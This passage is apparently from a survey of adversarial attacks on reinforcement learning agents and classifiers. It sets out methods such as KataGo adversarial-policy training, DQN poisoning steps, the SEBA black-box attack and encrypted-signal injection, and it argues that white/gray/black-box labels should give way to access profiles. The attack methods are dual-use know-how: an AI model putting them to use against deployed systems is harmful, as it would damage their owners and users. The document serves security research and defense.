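An attacker in a two-player contest can usually train on the negative of the victim's reward. A neutral agent can't, because it doesn't see the victim's rewards and the game need not be zero-sum. Peng and colleagues instead reward their agents for two visible signs of failure, damage to the victims and delays to their task. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, estimates the damage and delays from each agent's limited view.

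The neutral agents cut the victims' winning rate by 87–96% on four maps in the strategy game StarCraft II. In a driving simulator, they cut it by 80% on a highway and 40% at an intersection. The estimated reward mattered more on some maps than others. On one map, the agents cut winning rates by 80% with it and 15% with an older reward design, but on another they cut them by 90% with either design.

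These attackers change nothing directly, but they do have to train. The victims' policies stay fixed while the neutral agents learn. Training took 2 million episodes on one map and would have taken 18 million with the older reward design. Nobody could run that many episodes on a real highway, so a real attacker would need a simulator containing the victim or something very similar.

An attacker can also poison an agent that is still learning by acting in the environment they share. According to *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this is more restrictive than changing the environment directly. The attacker cannot induce some target policies, and it is computationally hard to determine which ones.

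### Whether control implies knowledge

Control needs a separate account from knowledge because an attacker can change a component without being able to read it. An attacker can jam a signal without reading it, and Hadamard perturbs agents' observations without seeing them. Control does come with knowledge in Daze, where the simulator's author knows the dynamics from having written them.

An attacker can even change a signal without being able to read it. In *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024) connected a robot arm in Atlanta, moved by a human operator, to a second arm in Tokyo that copied its movements. The system encrypted the signals between the arms with a method that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The method also lets an attacker without the key multiply an encrypted number $m$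 by a factor $k$, so that the receiver decrypts $km$.

With $k = -1$, the attacker changes a command to turn 10 degrees left into a command to turn 10 degrees right, without ever learning the angle. If the attacker also flips the signals coming back from Tokyo, the operator sees and feels a normal left turn.

The attacker does need to know something about the arm. Flipping left and right works because turning either way obeys the same physics, whereas flipping up and down would normally reveal the attack because of gravity. Kwon and colleagues also ran the attack inside their own control software instead of intercepting the network, and assumed that the multiplication works for any number. The arms followed a person rather than a learned policy, but an agent that sent its actions over such a link would have the same weakness.

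An attacker may also be able to read a signal without understanding the component it affects. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) describe an attacker who shuffles the names of the states before training and applies the same shuffle to everything the victim observes. The victim learns false dynamics, although the attacker doesn't need to know any transition probabilities.

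Even a victim that knows about the attack can't simply reverse it, because it doesn't know which shuffle the attacker drew. Lu and colleagues prove that the victim's expected loss is at least $\epsilon P_e$, where $\epsilon$ is a minimum loss from using the wrong policy and $P_e$ is the probability that the victim's best guess about the true dynamics is wrong. If two environments are equally likely and the observations don't help distinguish them, $P_e$ is one half. The attack would be much weaker if the victim could recognize states in some other way, for example from camera images, where a wall looks like a wall whatever its label.

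The objection is more convincing for attackers who have time to experiment. The 2022 attacker did not know at first how wind affects a spaceship, and it learned by changing the wind and reading the victim's states and actions. But reading those states and actions is a separate kind of access from controlling the wind. An attacker who can only flip encrypted commands cannot see the effects, so it cannot learn from them. And because Daze's victim calculates its rewards outside the simulator, the attacker could not learn what the victim was training its robot to do, however long it ran the simulator.

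## How the same attack changes label as access changes

An attacker can have one kind of access while designing an attack and another while carrying it out. Someone who trains a surrogate on a downloaded copy of Pong needs the game to design the attack, but only needs to alter the screen to carry it out. Papers usually give the whole attack a single label, even when the two kinds of access differ a lot.

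### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, capturing stones by surrounding them and competing for territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversarial policies against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

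The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, which the paper calls gray-box access. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers chose not to let the attacker use them. This restriction makes the result relevant to anyone who can run a commercial program without seeing inside it. The paper's appendix says human players can attack KataGo "in a white-box manner", because they can download the weights. The labels differ because "gray-box" refers to the access the attacker used and "white-box" to the access anyone could get.

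The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary started as a small network with random weights.
2. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
4. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a harder opponent. It began with early versions of KataGo, then faced the latest version with more and more visits.

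The last step requires old versions of the program, which the gray-box label doesn't cover. KataGo's developers publish theirs, but the owner of a commercial program might not.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary. This one gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

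This cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits. Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days on one Nvidia V100 processor), or 14% of the researchers' estimate for training KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs.

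### Access during the game

The adversary also needs KataGo's network at execution time, because it predicts KataGo's replies before every move. With the same training, the passing adversary won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it predicted replies from the network alone, and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. The cyclic adversary gained nothing from simulating the search in tests against KataGo with up to 128 visits, so how much execution-time access helps depends on the attack.

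Wang and colleagues then used the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. They describe attacks on unseen programs as "an extreme case of a black-box attack". The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also still predicting KataGo's replies, so its opponents often made moves it had not predicted.

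One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, enough of an advantage for a human professional to beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt, which is closed-source.

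The human players who used this strategy had only the access of an ordinary opponent. But the strategy came from about a million training games that required gray-box access to KataGo. A label based only on what the players knew would leave out how the attack was found.

### Later attacks on defended programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of image-processing network.

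The table shows the win rates of adversaries trained against each program. The last column compares the adversary's training compute with the victim's. The adversary's total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Victim | Win rate at 4,096 victim visits | Win rate at 65,536 victim visits | Adversary's compute as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 97% | — | 10% |
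| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | — | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | — | 78% | 467% |

The first row gives 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's compute. The last row is high because the transformer had relatively little training.

The defenses worked against the adversaries they were trained on. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 3% against the May 2024 version, after KataGo had trained on its positions. But a new adversary then won 75%. An attacker with lasting gray-box access can keep adapting, but the next update may stop one who has only a finished attack.

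Access to older versions may help too. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary without the earlier versions. It won 81% of games against the final version with 512 visits but only 4% with 4,096. The adversary trained through all nine rounds won 59% with 4,096 visits, but it also used about five times as much compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the older versions.

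*When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds related weaknesses in agents trained by self-play in simplified poker and other games. The attacker removes some of the moves available to an agent. The attack transfers between agents, and the victims don't recover with more training.

### Three ways the label can change

The owner may publish the weights or, as Salem and colleagues point out, put the model on customers' devices. Anyone who has the weights or one of those devices can then attack the same model as a white-box attacker.

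An attacker may also gain white-box access by copying the model through queries. Wang and colleagues propose giving the adversary an extra network trained to predict KataGo's moves. They call the attack white-box if this network starts from KataGo's weights and black-box if it starts from random weights, although the rest of the attack is the same. Training from random weights would need far more data. They cite earlier work that took tens of millions of time steps to imitate agents in simulated control tasks, and expect Go to take even more.

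Finally, a surrogate may gradually become accurate enough for its gradients to work on the victim. Papers usually still call such an attack black-box, however accurate the surrogate becomes. A surrogate may also add little. According to *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, an earlier attack that trained a surrogate of its victim improved its success rate only marginally.

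### What a copy recovers

A good copy responds like the original to most inputs. The attacker can compute gradients on the copy and practice against it repeatedly without using up a query limit or alerting the original's owner.

A copy of the policy network doesn't include the rest of the agent. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional without search, and that with 512 visits of search it is far stronger than any human. A thief who took only the network would still have to write or obtain the search code. Copying the policy also doesn't reveal the environment dynamics, the owner's simulator or the learner's internal state.

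An imperfect copy may also have different weaknesses from the original. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing won nearly every game against the latest version without search, but by the end of its training it won only about 22% of games against an older, weaker version. Similar playing strength doesn't guarantee similar weaknesses either. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), a study of agents for a card game, closely matched agents differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the comparison used only one training run per agent. The study also found that more accurate imitators don't necessarily play better.

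An attacker who has KataGo's weights can play an exact copy against it, but the copy will win only about half its games. Tseng and colleagues tried to do better by training an adversary that started from KataGo's weights, but its win rate in training stayed flat for 50 million steps. They couldn't rule out later improvement, and they didn't use gradients through the victim, so they tested only one use of white-box access.

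### Query budgets and SEBA

An attacker who can query a model a billion times has very different access from one who can query it a thousand times. Any description of access should therefore include how many queries the attacker can make and when they make them.

*SEBA*, a black-box attack from November 2025, was designed to need fewer trials. Its main victims control simulated robots from images. The attacker can change each color value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. It can query the victim for actions and see the rewards, but it can't see the victim's weights or gradients. It trains several models:

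- A world model learns from recorded play to predict the next image and reward. For each real step, it generates four imagined ones.
- A value model estimates how much reward the victim will collect when it sees altered images.
- A generator learns to alter images in ways that lower this estimate. Its gradients come from the value model, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's.
- A discriminator learns to tell altered images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see.

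Preparing the attack takes 160,000 steps in the environment and 800,000 queries to the victim. During the attack, the generator alters each image without querying the victim.

The world model saves environment steps but not victim queries. Without it, the attack did similar damage with the same number of queries, but needed 800,000 environment steps instead of 160,000. The query count probably stayed the same because the victim also has to choose the actions in the imagined steps. One real step and four imagined ones would take five queries, which matches the five-to-one ratio of environment steps.

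The table compares SEBA with other attacks on two of the five robot tasks. OPTIMAL and PA-AD train adversarial policies, which here choose changes to the victim's observations. SimBA and Square search for a new perturbation at every step by querying the victim. PGD stands for projected gradient descent.

| Attack | Label | Victim queries in training | Victim queries per step of attack | Cheetah Run score (859 without attack) | Walker Walk score (944 without attack) |
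|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBA | black-box | 800,000 | 0 | 2 | 36 |
| OPTIMAL | black-box | 4 million | 0 | 272 | 631 |
| SimBA | black-box | none | 400 | 52 | 69 |
| Square | black-box | none | 202 | 183 | 752 |
| PA-AD | white-box | 4 million | 0 | 147 | 324 |
| PGD | white-box | none | 20 | 151 | 343 |

OPTIMAL and PA-AD also used 4 million environment steps each, 25 times as many as SEBA. Both were designed for agents that observe short lists of numbers. Here they had to choose changes to about 21,000 color values, so the comparison may be a poor guide to how well they work in their usual setting.

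An attacker who has the victim's weights could also run SEBA, so its lead over the white-box attacks doesn't mean weights are useless. In three Atari games, PA-AD did more damage than SEBA. In Pong, PA-AD lowered the victim's score from 21 to −21, while SEBA lowered it to 3. But PA-AD used 2 million victim queries in training, compared with 400,000 for SEBA.

We can write the total number of victim queries over an attack of $T$ steps as

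$$Q(T) = Q_{\text{design}} + qT$$

where $Q_{\text{design}}$ is the number of queries in training and $q$ is the number per step of the attack. SimBA needs fewer queries than SEBA for attacks of under 2,000 steps, and more for longer ones. Suppose the victim's owner allows 10,000 queries a day. SEBA's attacker would need 80 days to prepare but could then attack for as long as it liked. SimBA's attacker could start immediately but could attack only 25 steps a day.

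The black-box label covers both of these attackers and the earlier imitation attack that took tens of millions of time steps. Attacks with this label also differ in their access to rewards. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* describes attacks that use the victim's training rewards as having a "relaxed" black-box threat model. SEBA trains its value model on rewards from the victim's environment, so by that standard it would probably count as relaxed too.

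### Whether convertible access makes the labels meaningless

A black-box attacker who can copy the victim can become a white-box attacker, so the original label may seem a poor measure of the danger. This is a good reason not to treat "black-box" as a permanent property of a system. If an owner keeps the weights secret but allows unlimited queries, attackers may still obtain a usable copy.

An attacker who starts with black-box access usually needs time or queries to learn more, and researchers can measure and report how much. U2's attacker learns about the environment during an exploration phase, and an attacker who imitates a victim from observed play has to spend time recording that play. A system that takes 50 million queries to copy is safer from an attacker with a small query budget than one that takes 5,000, even though both are black-box at first.

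For Go, Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the victim in a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. With white-box access, a 50% win rate takes no training compute, because the attacker can play the victim's own policy. With gray-box access, 2,223 GPU-days were enough to train the cyclic adversary, which wins about 97% of games against the undefended KataGo with 4,096 visits.

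Experiments of this kind can only show that a certain amount is enough, and a better method might need much less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, describes MADRID, which searches for situations an agent handles badly and doesn't train an adversary. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with deep search.

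The compute an attack needs also depends on what the attacker already has. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 GPU-days to train in total, or 9% of its victim's compute. But 3,378 of those GPU-days went into an earlier adversary, so an attacker who already had that one would need only the remaining 293, or 0.7% of the victim's compute.

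## Why one scale from white to black does not order attackers

Papers can give different labels to attackers with the same access, even when the victim is an image classifier, which has fewer parts to know about than an agent and its environment. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls an attacker gray-box if it can query the victim, because each reply reveals something about the model. It reserves "black-box" for attackers who rely on a surrogate and never contact the victim. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), another survey of attacks on vision systems, calls both kinds of attacker black-box.

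In papers about defenses, the label often also covers whether the attacker knows about the defense. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) presents a plug-in that detects altered images. Its gray-box attacker knows the whole classifier but not that the plug-in is there. The black-box attacker in *Divided We Fall* (2025) doesn't know about any defense either. In *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that security researchers normally assume attackers know the defenses, and they call an attacker who doesn't "naïve".

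The table applies four of these definitions to the same attackers.

| Attacker | Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | *Beyond Vulnerabilities* | *DAFAR* | Duddu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only a surrogate | black | black | black | no access |
| Queries the model but knows nothing about its internals | gray | black | black | black |
| Knows the architecture but not the weights | gray | gray | not defined | gray |
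| Knows the whole model but not its defense | white | white | gray | white |

A single set of definitions can also give the same attacker two labels. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks, counts access to surrogate datasets as gray-box knowledge. But it also describes black-box attackers as often using a substitute model, which they would usually have to train on such a dataset.

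### Labels that refer to different things

Reinforcement learning has more parts, so there is more room for disagreement. Sun and colleagues, who designed the VA2C-P poisoning attack, use three labels. An "omniscient" attacker knows both the learner's model and the MDP, a white-box attacker knows only the learner's model, and a black-box attacker knows neither. No label fits an attacker who knows the MDP but not the learner. Rakhsha and colleagues' 2020 paper has such an attacker, and Sun and colleagues list it as omniscient.

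In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study an attacker who sits between several learning agents and their environment. It can read the states, actions and rewards, and can change the actions and rewards. They define three settings:

- The white-box attacker has full information about the environment.
- The gray-box attacker has no prior information about the environment or the agents' algorithm, but someone has given it a target policy.
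- The black-box attacker doesn't have a target policy either. It has only a reward function of its own, which scores how well the agents' behavior serves its purposes.

Under Liu and Lai's definitions, gray-box and black-box attackers differ in their instructions. Suppose two attackers have the same access to a fleet of delivery robots. A client tells the first which way the robots should turn at every junction, and tells the second only to maximize the client's profit. The first attacker is gray-box and the second is black-box, although they know the same things about the robots.

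This distinction has some merit. The most profitable route depends on the roads, so a client who works it out and shares it also shares information about the environment. A white-box attacker could calculate that route itself. But a target policy can also be arbitrary, in which case it contains no information about the environment, and it never contains information about the victim.

In their 2026 survey of attacks on robots, Liu, Guo and colleagues keep the three usual labels but add a fourth, the "system-level" attacker, who may have access to the robot's network, its passwords or its messages to other robots. They also treat physical closeness to the robot as a separate dimension. Neither addition has an obvious place on a scale from white to black.

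### Checking a table of five attackers

Zhao and colleagues, whose attacker works from recordings, avoid some of these problems by listing four components separately. Their table compares their attacker with four earlier ones. Two are the transfer attackers of Huang and colleagues. The other two come from an early poisoning attack in Behzadan and Munir's *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) and from Lin and colleagues' work on choosing the best moments to attack.

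| Attacker | Weights | Architecture | Training algorithm | Training environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, better informed | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Huang and colleagues, less informed | no | yes | no | yes |
| Behzadan and Munir | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lin and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Zhao and colleagues | no | no | no | no |

Zhao and colleagues use the table to argue that their black-box assumption is the strictest, and on the four components it lists, it is. But their attacker also needs 500 recorded episodes that include the victim's actions, and the table has no column for recordings. Huang and colleagues' attackers can design their perturbations without seeing the victim act, so if the table had a column for recordings, Zhao and colleagues' attacker would no longer have the least access.

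Zhao and colleagues write that Behzadan and Munir's attacker can periodically sample the victim's parameters and architecture, but their table lists that attacker as having access to neither, so the row needs checking.

Behzadan and Munir's attacker wants a DQN agent that is learning Pong to learn to lose. It can alter the screen images but not the score. The attack has five steps:

1. Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains its own DQN agent to lose at Pong, using the negative of the victim's reward.
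2. It creates a replica of the victim's network with random weights.
3. At each step of the victim's training, it looks up what the losing agent would do in the next state.
4. It uses the replica to find a small change to the next screen images that makes this action look best.
5. It trains the replica on the altered experience and shows the altered images to the victim.

The victim soon scored lower than an agent trained without interference, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. The evidence is a single chart of one game. In a separate test, more than 70% of the perturbations calculated on one DQN network also worked on another. The two networks had similar architectures and trained on the same recorded experience, so the test doesn't measure how well the attack works when the attacker guesses the architecture wrong.

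According to Behzadan and Munir, the attacker knows the format of the input, the victim's reward function and roughly how often the victim refreshes its target network. The target network is a copy of the main network that DQN holds fixed for a while to keep training stable. The attacker doesn't know the weights or the exact architecture, so the table is right about both and Zhao and colleagues' text is wrong.

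The mistake probably comes from two passages about sampling that the attacker does not do. In the first, Behzadan and Munir describe the target network as a copy of the main network that DQN samples at regular intervals. In the second, they sample the victim's networks to test whether DQN is vulnerable to perturbations at all.

The other two entries in the row are also right. The attacker has to know the algorithm, because the replica is a DQN network, and needs the game to train its losing agent. But the table has no column for the reward function. Sun and colleagues describe the same attack as requiring no knowledge of the MDP, although the reward function is part of the MDP. Behzadan and Munir suggest that an attacker could estimate the rewards from the agent's behavior, but their experiment uses the real ones.

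### Attackers that cannot be ranked

A scale from white to black has to place any two attackers at the same point or one above the other. If all we know is what each attacker can access, we can be sure that one has more access only when it has at least as much access to every component and more to at least one. The attacker with more access can do everything the other can, because it can ignore whatever it doesn't need.

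Many pairs don't meet this condition. In Zhao and colleagues' table, Lin and colleagues' attacker has the victim's weights but not the environment, while Huang and colleagues' attackers have the environment but not the weights. Each can do something the other can't, so ranking them depends on which component we consider more important.

We can count how often this happens. If an attacker either has or lacks each of $n$ components, there are $2^n$ possible profiles. When one profile contains another, each component is in both profiles, only in the larger one, or in neither. That gives $3^n$ combinations, of which $2^n$ compare a profile with itself. The number of pairs that can't be ranked is therefore

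$$\binom{2^n}{2} - \left(3^n - 2^n\right)$$

With one component, there are only two profiles and they can be ranked, which is why a scale works reasonably well for an attacker who either has a classifier's parameters or doesn't. The four components in the table give 16 profiles and 120 pairs, 55 of which can't be ranked. With ten components, 89% of pairs can't be ranked.

These figures are for independent components, but someone who has usable weights normally has the architecture too. Without the profiles that include weights but no architecture, 12 profiles remain, and 24 of their 66 pairs still can't be ranked. Among the five attackers in the table, 4 of the 10 pairs can't be ranked.

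The 16 profiles can still be ranked, but there are 1,680,384 ways to do so without ties and without placing a profile below one it contains. A points system, with perhaps three points for the weights and two for the environment, picks one of these rankings. No choice of points suits every attack. The weights may be more useful than the environment for flipping a trained agent's next action, but less useful for poisoning training.

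A comparison of two attackers should count only the components that affect the attack in question. Any two attackers differ in some way, so if we counted every component, we could rank hardly any pair. An attacker who knows only what color a robot is would no longer rank below one who knows everything else about it. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) applies a similar rule to attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, and considers two attacks comparable only if the attackers match on the dimensions relevant to their goal.

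Weights and environments both pass this test, because the victim's weights make test-time attacks more damaging and knowing the dynamics makes reward poisoning cheaper.

A scale based on knowledge would place some attackers who fail above others who succeed, because success also depends on what the attacker can change. Liu and Lai prove a multi-agent version of Rangi and colleagues' result that, in some environments, even a white-box attacker fails if it can change only rewards or only actions. Liu and Lai's proof covers attackers whose strategy depends only on the current state and whose total interference must grow more slowly than time. A gray-box attacker who can change both rewards and actions succeeds against any no-regret agents.

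### Ranking attackers by success

Another way to get a single order is to run the attacks and rank the attackers by how much damage they do. This works for a given victim, goal and budget, but the ranking also depends on which attacks researchers have invented so far.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) give an example from image classification in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*. They adapted a strong attack for an attacker who sees the classifier's top label and its confidence in that label. With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly outperformed the best earlier attack designed for this access, but it mostly did worse than an existing attack that uses only the label.

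Seeing the confidence can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can ignore it and run the label-only attack. The result therefore shows that researchers haven't yet found a good way to use the confidence. Seeing the confidence for every label clearly helps. With 10,000 queries, attacks with this information succeeded almost every time, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time.

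Comparisons can also mislead when one attacker has extra resources. ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models, needed fewer queries than Square, an older attack that doesn't. Suya and colleagues added the same four surrogates to Square in the simplest way they could. Their version first tests the victim with images that fool the surrogates, and queries it further only if these fail.

| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
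|---|---|---|---|
| Square | no | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square with surrogates | yes | 100% | 117 |

The original comparison made ODS-RGF look like the better method, but much of its advantage came from having the surrogates.

Limiting attacks by time instead of iterations can also reverse their ranking. Suya and colleagues compared variants of FGSM that attack a surrogate repeatedly. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran for 100 iterations, but better when both had the same amount of time, because it is nearly twice as fast. In reinforcement learning, the choice of victim can reverse a ranking too. The black-box attack SEBA did more damage than the white-box attack PA-AD to simulated robots, but less to agents playing Atari games.

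Measured success is more useful for finding out what one kind of access is worth. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing the same attacker with and without it:

$$\Delta_c = M(\text{access including } c) - M(\text{the same access without } c)$$

where $M$ is a measure of success and $c$ is the component in question. Everything else, including the number of queries, has to stay the same. Casper and colleagues' football experiment came close to this, because its attackers differed mainly in what they could see inside the victim. Most comparisons between papers change several things at once.

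### Keeping only the extremes

Even if "gray-box" is too vague, it is reasonable to keep "white-box" and "black-box" as long as "white-box" means access to everything and "black-box" means access to nothing. Every other profile then lies between these two, so both can be ranked against all the others.

Few attackers are at either extreme. VA2C-P's white-box attacker doesn't know the environment dynamics, and Liu and Lai's white-box attacker doesn't need to know the agents' algorithm. At the black-box end, even Hadamard's attacker has to know the input format. "White-box" and "black-box" are still useful when the author names the single component they describe, as in "white-box access to the policy".

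A related proposal is to test systems only against the strongest attacker, because an agent that withstands an attacker with complete access will also withstand anyone with less. This is a good reason to assume, when testing a defense, that the attacker knows about the defense.

An attacker with complete control of an agent could replace its policy, so any useful test has to limit what the attacker can change. Under such limits, no single attacker is the strongest. One might have complete knowledge and control of the rewards, another might have complete knowledge and control of the observations, and an agent might withstand only one of them.

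An agent may also survive a test only because the attack was weak. For example, Tseng and colleagues' Go adversary that started from KataGo's own weights did worse than adversaries with less access.

Owners can't learn which parts of a system are most worth protecting by testing against only the strongest attacker. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) argue that assuming too much access gives an inaccurate picture of the threat. Their example is a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture. Its owner keeps private the training data and some of the features the detector examines, such as a program's reputation score. A test that gives the attacker all this information can't show whether keeping it private helps.

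### Describing access in several parts

Several papers replace the scale with a list. Suciu and colleagues' list, called FAIL, has four dimensions:

- **Features:** which parts of the input the attacker can read
- **Algorithm:** what it knows about the learning algorithm
- **Instances:** which training examples it has
- **Leverage:** which parts of the input it can change

The FAIL framework separates what an attacker can read from what they can change, which the usual labels don't. It would distinguish an attacker who can watch a robot's camera feed from one who can replace it. But Suciu and colleagues designed it for classifiers, so it doesn't cover environment dynamics or rewards.

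Suya and colleagues also use four dimensions, all of which describe black-box attackers on image classifiers:

- whether the attacker can query the model before the final attack
- whether a reply contains only the top label, confidences for the top few labels or confidences for all of them
- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the model's training data
- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

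An attacker who can't query gets no replies, so the dimensions allow 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 published attacks and found none for 12 of the combinations. Some of the gaps are in realistic situations. They found no attacks for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the training data, although anyone can download such data. Only one attack was designed specifically for replies that give the top few confidence scores, which many commercial services return. A single black-box label would have hidden these gaps.

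This taxonomy would need major changes to work for reinforcement learning. It leaves out poisoning, and its data dimensions rely on a fixed training distribution. For an agent, the closest equivalent to those dimensions would be how accurately the attacker can simulate the environment.

Duddu and colleagues describe an attacker by seven properties: its goal, its role, whether it breaks the rules of that role, whether it adapts to replies, its knowledge of the model, the number of queries it can make and its knowledge of the training data. The role is especially useful for describing an attack like Daze, whose attacker supplies the simulator. The list of roles includes people who supply data, code or models, and users of the description can add others. But the description still rates knowledge of the model as white, gray or black, and it measures knowledge of the data by overlap with a training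 set.

### Access profiles for five attacks

An access profile for reinforcement learning needs entries for the policy, the learner, the environment and the rewards, along with a list of what the attacker can change. The table profiles five attacks. The Huang and colleagues entry covers attacks that transfer between agents trained with different algorithms, and the VA2C-P entry covers that attack's white-box version.

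| Attack | Policy | Learner | Environment | Rewards | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | no access | unknown | samples from a copy of the game | reads them in its copy | the victim's observations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 recorded episodes | unknown | no access | no access | the victim's current observation |
| VA2C-P | reads the weights during training | knows the algorithm | sees only the victim's experience | reads the victim's | states, actions or rewards in a limited number of training batches |
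| Daze | cannot query it | unknown | wrote the simulator | no access | simulated states and the effects of actions, plus a physical trigger |
| Cyclic Go adversary | queries it on any position | not used | knows the rules | knows who wins | its own moves |

Huang et al. and Zhao et al. both call their attackers black-box, but Huang's attacker has access to the environment and no information about the victim's behavior, while Zhao's has recordings of the victim and no access to the environment. VA2C-P's white-box attacker can't practice in the environment, whereas the gray-box Go adversary played about a million training games.

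None of the ten pairs of attackers in the table can be ranked. Even where one attacker knows more, the other can change something the first can't. For example, the Go adversary knows at least as much about every component as Huang and colleagues' attacker, but it can change what its victim sees only by playing a move.

Owners can use the table to check what a precaution would achieve. For example, keeping an agent's weights secret and refusing all queries would stop the white-box version of VA2C-P, though the attacker could switch to the weaker black-box version. It would also stop the Go adversary from training as it did. It would do nothing against the other three attacks, which use neither weights nor queries.

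A profile should also state when the attacker has each kind of access and how much of it. For example, after both attackers have finished preparing, cutting off queries would still weaken the Go adversary, but taking away Huang and colleagues' copy of the game would not weaken their attack.

Profiles also show what attackers could do together. If one attacker has an agent's weights and another has its simulator, cooperating gives them both, but two attackers with the same weights gain no new access. Calling all of them gray-box would hide this difference. Duddu and colleagues tested this kind of cooperation on a classifier of celebrity photographs. One attacker copied the classifier through queries and gave the copies to another, who tried to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the people in the training data. The second attacker was right 98–99% of the time with the copies, compared with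 70% with models trained independently of the classifier.
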